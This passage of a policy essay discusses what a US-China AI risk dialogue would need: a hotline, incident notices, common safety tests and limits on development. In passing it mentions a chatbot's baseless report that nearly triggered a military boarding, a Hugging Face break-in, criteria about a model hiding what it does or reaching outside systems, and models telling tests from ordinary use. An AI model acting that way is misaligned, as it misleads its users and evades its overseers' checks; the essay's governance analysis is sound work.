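**A hotline** needs almost no shared vocabulary. According to Wang, who relays a CNN report, an American military analyst in spring 2026 used an AI chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and troops were ready to board when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment. If the troops had boarded, an American official would have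 needed to reach a Chinese one within minutes, and neither would have needed to settle whether the chatbot's false report counted as a loss of control. Xiao's proposal to name emergency contact points in the relevant agencies would be enough for such a call.

**Incident notices** are harder to agree on, as the same case shows. No model escaped, a person caught the mistake and nobody was hurt. American officials could reasonably say that no incident had occurred, and Chinese officials that it was the most serious one of the year. Wang thinks the main unsettled question is who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security, and whether one side may set the threshold alone. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* lists shared definitions as the first of four functions for such talks, ahead of notification procedures. Officials who worked through that list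 in order could spend years on definitions.

Some participants in Shanghai suggested a way around this, which Graylin thought was the most practical proposal he heard. Each country would keep its own law, and the two would agree only on how to translate between them, as courts do in cross-border disputes. In practice, officials could fill in a short form recording whether the model acted without instructions, whether it reached systems outside its owner's control, whether it hid what it was doing, and whether people have stopped it. They could do this for the Hugging Face break-in without agreeing on whether it was a loss of control. They could also borrow from unofficial meetings, much as the P5 had the scientists' list to start from. These meetings already discuss loss of control and try to clarify terms, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application,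 and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

**Common tests** must be precise enough for two laboratories to get the same result. Several people in Shanghai told Graylin, without being asked, that they would support an international standard for safety evaluations, modelled on the work of the IAEA. Tests of whether AI models help users with weapons are the natural place to start. These tests would have to stay separate from China's existing standard, or the censorship objection would apply again.

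The two countries would have unequal access to each other's models. American testers can download most of the best Chinese models and check reported results themselves, but Chinese testers cannot do this with closed American models. MacCarthy and Schonander note that Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. China would therefore have to take American results on trust, or the United States would have to allow supervised testing, which MacCarthy and Schonander consider too politically sensitive even to put on the agenda. Tests for loss of control would be even harder, because a model may be able to distinguish them from ordinary use.

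**Limits on development** need the most definition and inspection. The Center for American Progress wanted the American and Chinese governments to begin discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development. MacCarthy and Schonander would postpone any such limits until the two sides had rebuilt some trust. Negotiators would at least have a shared unit of measurement, because Biden's revoked order, California's law and China's draft export controls all use the figure of 10^26 training operations.

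That number would be easier to agree on than the other terms. The two governments would also have to decide whether retraining an old model counts as training a new one, and what to do about a model that becomes more dangerous without further training because someone gives it better tools. Each would then have to let the other inspect its data centres. For now neither government wants a limit, so the difficulty of defining one is not yet what prevents an agreement.
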